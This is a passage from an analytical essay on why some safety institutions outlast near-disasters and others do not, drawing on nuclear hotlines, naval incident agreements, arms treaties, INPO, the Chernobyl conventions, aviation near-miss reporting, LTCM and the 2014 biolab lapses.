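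Two days later Kosygin used the same line to make a threat. Israeli troops were advancing into Syria, a Soviet ally, and he wrote that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviet Union was ready to act on its own, which "may bring us into a clash". Johnson moved American warships closer to Syria. The fighting stopped that day, and neither superpower intervened. Miller concludes that governments can use the hotline for whatever purpose they like, including pressure. President Carter later claimed to have sent his toughest message to Moscow over the hotline.

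In October 1973, during another war between Israel and its neighbours, Brezhnev sent a hotline message complaining that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. But when he threatened to send troops, he did so through the Soviet embassy in Washington, and American officials raised their nuclear alert level before replying. The hotline was working that night but made little difference, because neither government chose to rely on it.

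Miller also cites doubts that the line would survive anything beyond a very limited nuclear war. It is meant to help leaders avoid a nuclear war, and might fail when they needed it to end one that had already begun.

The evidence on the hotline's present state comes mainly from Moscow. Life.ru's news report *Горячие линии работают* ("The hotlines work", 2026) quotes Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, as confirming in June 2026 that the hotlines worked. He also said that the agreements on missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in place and that Russia did not intend to abandon them. RT's *Грушко подтвердил наличие канала экстренной связи России и НАТО* (2026) reports that his colleague Alexander Grushko said in October that an emergency channel between Russia and NATO was also working, and that the two sides used it when necessary. Both men represent a government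 that wants to look responsible, but they would gain little by claiming that a line worked if American officials knew it did not.

Regular military talks have been more fragile than the communication lines. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, American and Russian officers meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed to restore high-level military dialogue after a gap of more than four years, according to Ahram Online's *US and Russia agree to reestablish military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026).

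### American calls to China

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed an agreement to hold regular talks on safety at sea, and the two governments set up a hotline between their presidents the same year. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would talk to him. China held the crew for eleven days.

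The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. It did not help on 4 February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused, saying the Americans had not created the right atmosphere. Less than six weeks later, a Russian fighter struck an American drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Austin and the Russian defence minister talked the next day, even though the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia.

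The equipment was adequate in both cases, so the difference lies in how the governments regard the calls. China has withheld military contact when the other side offended it. In August 2022, for example, it suspended the maritime talks because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to answer until the Communist Party leadership has settled on a position, which takes time when an incident is unexpected.

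China also has a more substantial reason. American ships and aircraft patrol close to the Chinese coast, while Chinese forces seldom patrol close to California, so rules and channels that make these encounters safer benefit the United States more. If China wants the patrols to stop, some danger of an accident is useful to it, and a reliable telephone line would reduce that danger for the Americans.

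The two governments resumed the maritime talks in April 2024, after their presidents had met, so the arrangement has survived. But talks that one side suspends whenever relations worsen will mostly take place when they are less needed.

Frequent use does not ensure that a hotline stays open in a crisis. Miller notes that North and South Korea use theirs for daily routine business but interrupt it in periods of tension. By contrast, American and Russian officers set up a line to keep their aircraft apart over Syria and used it as often as ten or twelve times a day. Either air force could have lost planes in a collision.

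### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The American and Soviet navies faced a similar problem in the 1960s. The Washington Times (2008) describes how Soviet intelligence ships deliberately sailed into the path of American carriers. A carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind to launch and recover aircraft, so a small ship could disrupt flight operations or force a dangerous turn. Both sides also flew low over each other's ships and pointed weapons at them.

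In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* was guarding a carrier in the Sea of Japan when a Soviet destroyer scraped along its side. A second Soviet ship hit the *Walker* the next day. Nobody died, but the collisions were hard to dismiss, and in March 1968 the United States proposed talks. The Soviet Union did not reply for more than two years, even after one of its bombers flew low past an American carrier in May 1968 and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew.

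Moscow accepted in November 1970. That month a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean, and two Soviet sailors died. The collision may have contributed to the decision, but the growth of the Soviet fleet was probably more important. By 1970 the fleet was operating across the world's oceans, so it had more ships at risk and was beginning to need the same protection as the American navy.

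Naval officers did most of the negotiating, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Americans objected, partly because crews would keep arguing about how far apart they had been, and partly because a fixed distance could hamper surveillance. The final text contained no distances. John Warner, the American secretary of the navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it on 25 May 1972 at a summit in Moscow, five years after the *Walker* collisions. Because the agreement did not need the Senate's consent, it took effect the same day, as the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* records.

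According to FAS's summary of the rules, ships must take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other side's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. A ship watching another must keep far enough away not to "embarrass" or endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. They must warn nearby ships when submarines are exercising. Pilots must approach with great caution, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. In 1973 a protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

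A captain who sees a gun turning towards his ship cannot tell a drill from an attack until it is too late to respond. The agreement forbids such drills, so he does not have to guess. The navies also agreed on flag signals that a crew could hoist to show what their ship was about to do, so captains did not need a common language or a radio link.

Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. After an incident, the navies exchange information through their attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. The navies meet once a year to review the year's incidents.

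The United States nearly missed one of these meetings in 1980, according to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). That spring, months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans sent the *Harlan County*, a landing ship, to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The US Navy complained of six Soviet violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed. Its most senior officer considered postponing the review, due in Moscow on 12 May. The delegation went after a Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, argued that postponing would let the Soviet Union claim that the Americans had breached the agreement, and that the review was the proper place to complain about violations.

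The meetings remained cordial through the worst years of the early 1980s, even though the Americans refused to provide the usual lavish entertainment and the Soviet officers protested that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1981 a Soviet delegation that might have toured New York in earlier years was taken to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden shop in Virginia.

John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, told reporters in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". When a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, he said, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy had in turn changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers. By 1985, according to FAS, he considered incidents much rarer than in the years before the agreement.

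Lehman was enlarging the fleet to confront the Soviet navy, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the agreement's success. But he gave no yearly figures. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's history of the subject, reports that Winkler lists more than 300 incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies. That averages about seven a year up to 2016, when the history ends, but without a comparable count for the 1960s we can't tell whether incidents fell. Soviet crews were also gaining experience at sea, which might have reduced accidents anyway. The strongest evidence for the agreement is that officers on each side complained about particular practices and the other side dropped them.

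The agreement was also limited to international waters, and it did not settle the two governments' disagreements about where some of those waters were and what warships could do outside them. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the Americans had entered waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

The reviews outlasted the Soviet Union. The U.S. Navy reported that the delegations held one in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea, and discussed Russian interceptions of American aircraft. It is unclear whether the reviews have continued since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Winkler wrote that year that the war might justify withdrawing from agreements like this one, but that the negotiators had designed it for exactly such times.

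### How the limitation treaties ended

The ABM Treaty rested on the idea that missile defences could make war more likely. A country that struck first might destroy most of its enemy's missiles and hope to shoot down the rest, so each side agreed to leave itself open to retaliation. By 2001 President George W. Bush was more worried about a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, and he wanted defences that the treaty prohibited. That December he gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia was too weak to stop him or to offer him much for staying. It responded by dropping START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The American Senate and the Russian parliament had both approved it, but it had never taken effect because Russia's conditions, some of which concerned the ABM Treaty, were not met.

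The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over cheating. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001, as planned, so the Americans had to rely on intelligence that they would not fully disclose. They also disliked that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many such missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

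The Open Skies treaty let countries check what others were doing, but it didn't limit any weapons. It was especially useful to European governments with few satellites of their own. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021. The other members still use it.

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to eighteen inspections a year. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, though both governments said they would respect the caps. The treaty could be extended only once, which the two governments had done in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

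Nothing equivalent has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded two days after the treaty expired, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Any such deal would have run out in August. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant marking six months without limits, reported that Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions for a time, but that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China. According to the article, there was no dialogue, and Russia saw no point in making further proposals.

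In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no negotiations on reductions (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has always rejected three-way reductions on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller. On 20 November Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either two-way or three-way (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026).

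The Limited Test Ban Treaty and the NPT have fared much better. China, which never signed the test ban, conducted the last atmospheric nuclear test in 1980. The NPT has had more trouble. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, its members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared in 1963.

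### Why some lasted

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) looked at attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times to the present. They argue that whether these attempts succeed depends on how much states want the restraint and how feasible it is. States are reluctant to give up a weapon with high military value, even a horrible one. Restraint is more feasible if the rules are clear, if states can follow them and check on each other, and if few states need to agree. They add that some agreements work only until technology or politics changes.

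Shifts in the balance of power explain a good deal about the treaties that ended. Those treaties limited weapons at levels that suited both sides at the time, but later no longer suited at least one of them. The United States wanted missile defences more in 2001 than when it signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. China's missiles mattered little to the INF Treaty in 1987, but by 2019 the Americans thought an agreement between two countries was no longer enough.

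The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement do not depend on that balance. A larger Chinese arsenal gives neither Washington nor Moscow a reason to disconnect its line to the other. The test ban is also fairly safe from changes in relative strength, because the nuclear powers could keep testing underground and later simulate explosions on computers.

The NPT fits this explanation badly. It divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, which affects the balance of power more than any cap on missiles does. It has probably lasted because most members benefit from it. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their privileged position, and a country without nuclear weapons has some assurance that its neighbours will not build them either. A state that left would alarm its neighbours and might lose that assurance.

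Low cost only partly explains why some arrangements lasted, because several cheap or undemanding ones failed. The joint warning centre in Moscow would have cost $7 million and never opened. Open Skies required no country to give up a weapon, yet its two largest members left. The telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries costs almost nothing, but nobody answered when Austin wanted to use it in 2023. Governments sign cheap agreements more easily, but they still need a reason to use them.

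Whether both sides expect an arrangement to help them in a crisis explains more of these cases. In 1967 Johnson needed to explain what his aircraft were doing and Kosygin needed to deliver a warning, and both used the hotline. At sea, either navy could lose a ship or a crew. The Soviet Union did not answer the American invitation of 1968 until its fleet had more to lose. If this explanation is right, China may become more interested in rules at sea as its navy operates further from home and meets other navies near their own coasts. Its recent behaviour gives only limited support for that prediction.

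Arrangements seem more likely to survive periods of bad relations when professionals run them. The naval officers who met every spring knew the subject, had complaints to settle and could honestly say that they were not responsible for the invasion of Afghanistan. But they could meet only because their political leaders allowed it. The Pentagon could have cancelled the 1980 review, and in 2022 the Chinese government suspended talks that military officers ran. Professionals can maintain a useful arrangement and argue for it when politicians waver, but they cannot protect it from a government that wants to make a political point by stopping it.

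Easy verification is an advantage, but it also doesn't explain every case. Each side of the hotline can tell at once whether the other is answering, and fallout reveals an atmospheric test. But missile defence sites are large and visible from space, and the ABM Treaty still ended. The United States left it without accusing Russia of cheating. The INF Treaty is a better example of the harm weak verification can do. If inspectors had still been working in 2014, they might have settled the dispute over the Russian missile, although the American complaint about China would have remained.

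Whether a treaty had an end date made a small difference to whether it lasted. The test ban and the NPT have none, so a government that wants to leave has to announce its withdrawal and take the blame. New START had one, and it expired without anyone having to withdraw. But the ABM and INF treaties had no end date either, and the United States left both.

### Do cheap measures last because they constrain so little?

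A government has little reason to leave an agreement that never stops it from doing anything. On this view, the hotline's long life is almost a sign of its weakness, and longevity is a poor reason to prefer such measures. Lewis, Williams and colleagues doubted that the hotline could overcome distrust, so they might agree with part of this view.

The objection is partly right. The hotline did not stop either superpower from building tens of thousands of weapons, and the launch notices do not limit how many missiles each side can test. India and Pakistan kept exchanging lists through crises that the lists did nothing to prevent.

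But the Incidents at Sea Agreement did constrain its members. Soviet captains gave up forms of harassment that they evidently found useful, and American pilots changed how they intercepted bombers. The agreement limited behaviour in close encounters but not the size of the fleets, which was a smaller sacrifice than scrapping ships. Other measures that required little failed, which suggests that modest demands are not enough to make an arrangement last.

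A treaty can succeed even if it doesn't last. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles in the first three years of the INF Treaty, and those missiles did not reappear when the treaty ended. Removing a class of missiles for thirty years may well have prevented more danger than the Washington-Moscow hotline has in sixty. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The end of the Cold War accounts for much of that, but the treaties let each side see that the other was also making cuts.

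The two kinds of arrangement also supported each other. While New START was fully working, each government received regular data on the other's forces and could send inspectors to check it. An official who got a worrying hotline message or an unexpected launch notice had some independent knowledge to judge it by. Moscow says the lines still work, but the people who read the messages now have less of that knowledge.

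## What happened after near-disasters in civilian industries?

Most of the near misses described so far involved government forces, and a lasting agreement usually needed a rival's consent. When private firms are the source of the danger, a regulator can order them to change, so lasting safety institutions should be easier to create. Nuclear power companies and airlines did create them. Finance and biological research also had scares, but those did much less to produce lasting institutions.

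### Three Mile Island and its institute

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted, but the building around the reactor held in nearly all the radiation.

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, and the operators made the same mistake. They noticed in time, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged the company to give clearer instructions to every plant with such a reactor, but the warning never reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

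The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. They had started work on it before the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island told the industry, two months earlier, to police its own standards. The inquiry's report, as quoted by the consultancy StoneTurn (2011), already called the institute "recently created". *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, links the founding to the inquiry's instruction. The companies also hoped to escape stricter regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

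*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) gives the best-known explanation of why competing firms agreed to this. Before 1979 each company had kept to itself, and many managers treated a reactor much like a coal-fired boiler. After the accident, they saw that one badly run plant could turn the public and Congress against all nuclear plants. A company could not protect itself just by running its own reactors well, so it had a reason to care how its neighbours ran theirs. Rees calls this a "mutual internal threat". The theory requires only that executives believed another accident would put them out of business. It can hold even if Three Mile Island did not stop the growth of nuclear power, which was already in trouble years earlier.

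INPO's main tool is the inspection. At the time of the oil spill report, it visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about twenty. A third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing and discussing its findings. The inspectors looked at how people worked, including how operators handled emergencies on a simulator. They did not use a checklist, because INPO feared that plants would learn to tick boxes. INPO then shared the useful lessons with other plants without naming the site.

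INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40% got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and between 10% and 15% got a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year, in a closed room, INPO's president read all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 companies. Any chief executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One executive described the effect as having "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". StoneTurn, summarising Rees, calls the method "management by embarrassment".

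Insurance gave companies a financial reason to take the grades seriously. They insure their plants against damage and lost output through a mutual company they own. Its staff can see INPO's grades, and it charges highly rated plants less. It also requires members to belong to INPO or show that they have equally good oversight from elsewhere. No company had ever tried the alternative. A mutual insurer has an unusually strong interest in its members' safety because the other members pay when one has an accident.

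INPO needed several years to show that it could discipline a member. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric, where they learned that employees had been sleeping on the job. More inspections and sharper letters achieved little. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down, and an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Embarrassment alone had failed for more than two years, and INPO succeeded once the NRC had closed the plant, although people in the industry remember Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power.

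The industry's record improved a great deal. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission in 2010 that automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor had fallen from about seven a year to almost none, and that workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC had also tightened its rules after 1979, and companies earn more when their reactors run without interruption. The system did not catch everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the pressure. StoneTurn points out that the NRC had rated the plant among the best just beforehand.

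INPO keeps its grades secret so that plant staff will talk openly. It fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep them secret and won in 1993. Yet a group of industry leaders had recommended in 1985 that INPO name the best plants and those needing special attention, and StoneTurn thinks publication would strengthen INPO. But publication might make operators less frank, and INPO depends on what they tell inspectors. The regulator, the NRC, can still read the reports.

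### Chernobyl and the conventions

Three Mile Island had much less effect abroad. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, Sigvard Eklund, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), proposed two binding conventions after the accident. One would have required countries to report nuclear accidents promptly, and the other would have arranged help for a country that had one. The agency's Board of Governors rejected both and settled for guidelines, which appeared in 1984 and 1985. Some governments also insisted, as they often had before, that nuclear safety was a national responsibility.

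The Soviet Union seems to have learned little from Three Mile Island, or from warnings at its own plants. Accidents at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 and at Chernobyl itself in 1982 exposed weaknesses in a Soviet reactor design, the RBMK. In 1983, tests at another plant showed that the RBMK's control rods, which were meant to stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The authorities knew about the flaws and did little to correct them.

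On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor were running a safety test with important protections switched off. When the power began to surge, they dropped the control rods, which probably made the surge worse, and the reactor exploded. Fallout spread across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected the radiation two days later.

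This time the IAEA's members moved quickly. On 21 May the Board called for experts to draft the two conventions it had rejected after Three Mile Island. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and finished on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). A special session adopted both texts on 26 September, five months after the explosion. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* records that the notification convention took effect a month later and the assistance convention in February 1987.

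The comparison is unusually direct because the same organisation considered the same two proposals seven years apart. The main difference in 1986 was that radioactive material had crossed borders, and governments that had been content with guidelines now had contaminated farmland and frightened voters. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also more willing to cooperate than its predecessors, although it had tried to hide the accident at first.

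The IAEA is much of the reason the talks moved so quickly. In an essay on whether AI accidents would lead to treaties, the newsletter The Option Space argues that they would have taken far longer without the agency. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade Moscow to attend a conference organised by the West. The agency employed both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The experts could also start from its 1984 and 1985 guidelines. Three Mile Island may therefore have contributed to the conventions by prompting guidelines that governments could turn into law once they wanted to.

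The notification convention requires little of its members. A country must report an accident that has sent, or may send, radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident at once, and then details such as the weather and the likely path of the release. For other accidents, including those with nuclear weapons, it "may" notify. Three Mile Island would probably not have required a report, since so little radiation escaped. Governments did not agree in the convention to share near misses. They share them through a voluntary system that rich countries began testing in January 1980 and the IAEA extended to its own members in 1983. The system had collected 2,522 reports by April 1997.

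Governments took much longer to agree on how safe a reactor should be. In September 1986 the special session asked them to consider binding standards, possibly with IAEA staff checking compliance (IAEA, 1986). Serious work started only after a conference in 1991, and 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. Jankowitsch and Flakus explain in *International convention on nuclear safety* that the drafters wanted it to have an "incentive character". Members promise to follow general principles, such as having a regulator and planning for emergencies. About every three years they report on what they have done and question each other's reports.

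The convention contains no technical benchmarks or verification provisions, as the Carnegie Endowment (2015) points out. The drafters left out the IAEA's detailed safety codes, partly because they feared writing standards into law that would soon need changing. The 2011 Fukushima accident changed little. It received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led to a non-binding action plan, and a Swiss proposal to strengthen the convention failed in 2015. Governments can thus remain unwilling to accept new obligations even after a disaster, particularly if earlier treaties already cover the easier part of the problem.

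On 15 May 1989, almost all the companies and state bodies that ran reactors met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), modeled on INPO. Its first chairman, Lord Marshall, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us." WANO did its first peer review in Hungary in 1992. Its sanctions are weaker than INPO's, which the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* attributes to INPO's working under one country's laws and regulator. No regulator backs WANO, and a Russian operator and a French one do not share an insurer. Still, WANO has outlasted the Soviet Union and kept working after Russian troops occupied a Ukrainian nuclear plant in 2022.

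### The warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in bad weather. A controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were still far from the runway. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer in. The controller assumed they would stay higher until they had passed the hills. The aircraft hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

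About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ridge. The pilots told United, which had recently set up an internal programme for such reports. United warned its other pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's. The near miss led to a sensible fix, but only at United. Similarly, the warning from Davis-Besse would fail to reach Three Mile Island a few years later.

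The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by clarifying the rules on descent. In 1975 it also invited pilots and controllers to report their mistakes and promised not to punish most of them. But pilots had reason not to confide in an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, sixteen months after the crash.

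The system protects the identity of people who report. The reporter's name and telephone number go on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts may call to clarify something before they remove the strip, stamp it with the date and send it back to the reporter. NASA keeps no record of who wrote the report. It alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards, and puts the anonymous text in a public database.

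The returned strip also gives pilots a reason to report their mistakes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot can show that a report went to NASA within ten days, though it may still record the violation. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence. FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the reports themselves as evidence, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

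The reports can show that a hazard exists, but not how often a mistake happens, because people choose whether to send them, and a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to write than one who noticed something odd. The general improvement in air safety began before the reporting system, so it should not be credited to the system. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that major accidents fell from about 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying at least ten times as much. Better aircraft and navigation account for a good part of the decline.

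NASA has run the system for fifty years and received about two million reports. But it was set up after a crash. The near miss six weeks earlier became important only after that crash, when investigators could see how useful the warning would have been.

### The hedge fund that nearly failed

Long-Term Capital Management was an American hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients. Its partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.8 billion of its own capital and about $125 billion in assets, mostly bought with borrowed money. A 4% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out its capital. It also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, with a face value of more than $1 trillion.

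In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and nervous investors sold the kinds of assets the fund owned. By late September the fund had lost almost all its capital. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that its collapse would force dozens of banks to sell at once, so they called together the heads of the largest ones. On 23 September fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion and take over the fund. The firms then sold off its positions gradually, and the wider financial system escaped serious harm.

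In May 1998, before the rescue, Brooksley Born, who headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had asked whether the government should regulate derivatives traded privately between firms. The Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve publicly opposed her asking. In October, weeks after the rescue, Congress barred the commission from making new rules on these contracts for six months, even though the rescue might have strengthened Born's position.

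The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two main market regulators published the official inquiry, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, in April 1999. It identified excessive borrowing as the central problem and recommended that hedge funds disclose more and that banks lend to them more carefully. It did not recommend regulating the funds directly. Congress did not pass the disclosure requirements. In November 1999 the same agencies recommended leaving most privately traded derivatives outside the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's control, and the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 did so.

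After its near miss, finance therefore ended up with less regulation than Born had proposed and a firmer legal basis for avoiding it. Officials who wanted to free the market already had their own proposal, and the rescue did not discredit it. No public money had gone into the fund, so it was easy to argue that private firms could look after themselves. In September 2008, losses on the kind of derivatives that had been exempted brought down the insurer AIG, which the government rescued with an initial loan of $85 billion. Congress put most such contracts under regulation in July 2010.

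Finance is a difficult case for Rees's theory. The banks were hostages of each other more literally than the nuclear companies were, because they had lent to the same fund and to one another, so fourteen competitors paid to save it. But they dealt with the shared danger through that payment and, in 1999, some voluntary guidelines on managing risk. Nobody was threatening to close their business, and the most powerful officials in the field agreed with their approach.

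Voluntary supervision of investment banks also failed. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a 2004 programme in which the Securities and Exchange Commission left the largest banks to assess their own risks. The commission's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### The laboratory lapses of 2014

In June 2014 scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) thought they had killed some anthrax bacteria and, without testing this properly, sent the bacteria to colleagues in less secure laboratories. Dozens of workers may have been exposed. On 1 July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and some of the virus was still alive. The CDC then disclosed that another of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with a deadly strain and sent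 it to a poultry laboratory. Nobody fell ill in any of these episodes.

The CDC closed the two laboratories involved and stopped sending out samples from its high-security laboratories while it reviewed its procedures. These changes did not extend to other agencies. In May 2015 the Defense Department found that an army laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax that was also supposed to be dead for about a decade. The shipments had gone to nearly 200 laboratories. Like the pilots at TWA, the army's scientists worked outside the organisation where the earlier incident had happened.

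On 17 October 2014 the White House went further and paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make the viruses that cause influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or easier for mammals to catch through the air. None of the summer's lapses had involved such an experiment. Critics had wanted limits on this research since 2011, when two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. The lapses strengthened their case by making it harder to claim that the best laboratories did not have accidents.

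The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department replaced it with a framework under which a panel reviewed such experiments before the department funded them. The panel examined only a handful of projects over the next several years, partly because officials decided that most research fell outside its scope. After the Covid-19 pandemic renewed the argument, the White House published a broader policy in May 2024, covering every federal agency that pays for biological research. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered his officials to replace it within 120 days and to pause funding for dangerous experiments in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

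Biology has thus had a series of policies but no institution to maintain them. All of the policies relied on federal funding, which gave the government strong control over universities but less over private laboratories. A new administration could rewrite them without approval from Congress. Nobody outside government had enough of a stake in any particular version to defend it the way power companies would defend INPO or pilots would defend their reporting system.

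### What the successful industries had in common

The amount of harm does not fully explain the pattern. Three Mile Island killed nobody but produced one of the strongest institutions in this group. It destroyed an expensive reactor and frightened the public, however, so it was a more damaging near miss than the one over Virginia or the accidents in the CDC's laboratories. The owners of other reactors could easily imagine suffering the same loss. In 1998 the hedge fund's investors lost heavily, but the banks that had lent to it, whose behaviour needed to change, escaped.

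A credible threat from outside the industry seems to matter more. The oil spill commission judged that nuclear companies and airlines became safer mainly because neither the public nor the government would let them keep operating if they had many accidents. INPO had the backing of a regulator that closed plants and an insurer that could refuse cover. NASA's system works because the FAA can punish pilots and has agreed in advance when it will not. Industry self-policing was effective in these cases as an addition to government power, but it failed where it replaced regulation, as with the investment banks after 2004.

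The small number and similarity of the firms also helped. In 2011 only 26 companies ran American reactors, they used a few well-known designs, and they did not compete much with one another. After Deepwater Horizon, the commission wanted the oil industry to copy INPO, but warned that oil firms were more varied, guarded their technology and feared antitrust lawsuits. It also insisted that the new body be independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby. The industry instead founded its Center for Offshore Safety inside the Institute in 2011.

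Another advantage is that INPO and NASA employ people whose job is to pass warnings between organisations. In 1974 United's pilots knew about the problem with the approach to Dulles, and in 1977 an engineer knew about the problem with the valve, but it was nobody's job to tell everyone else.

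## When is a near miss read as a warning?

United's pilots and the engineer who wrote about Davis-Besse at least recognised a close call as a warning, but many people don't. According to *Interpreting near misses*, an article from the American workplace health association AIHA, most people see near misses as false alarms until somebody gets hurt. Experiments since 2008 mostly support this, except when the near miss makes the harm easy to picture.

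### Near misses that reassure

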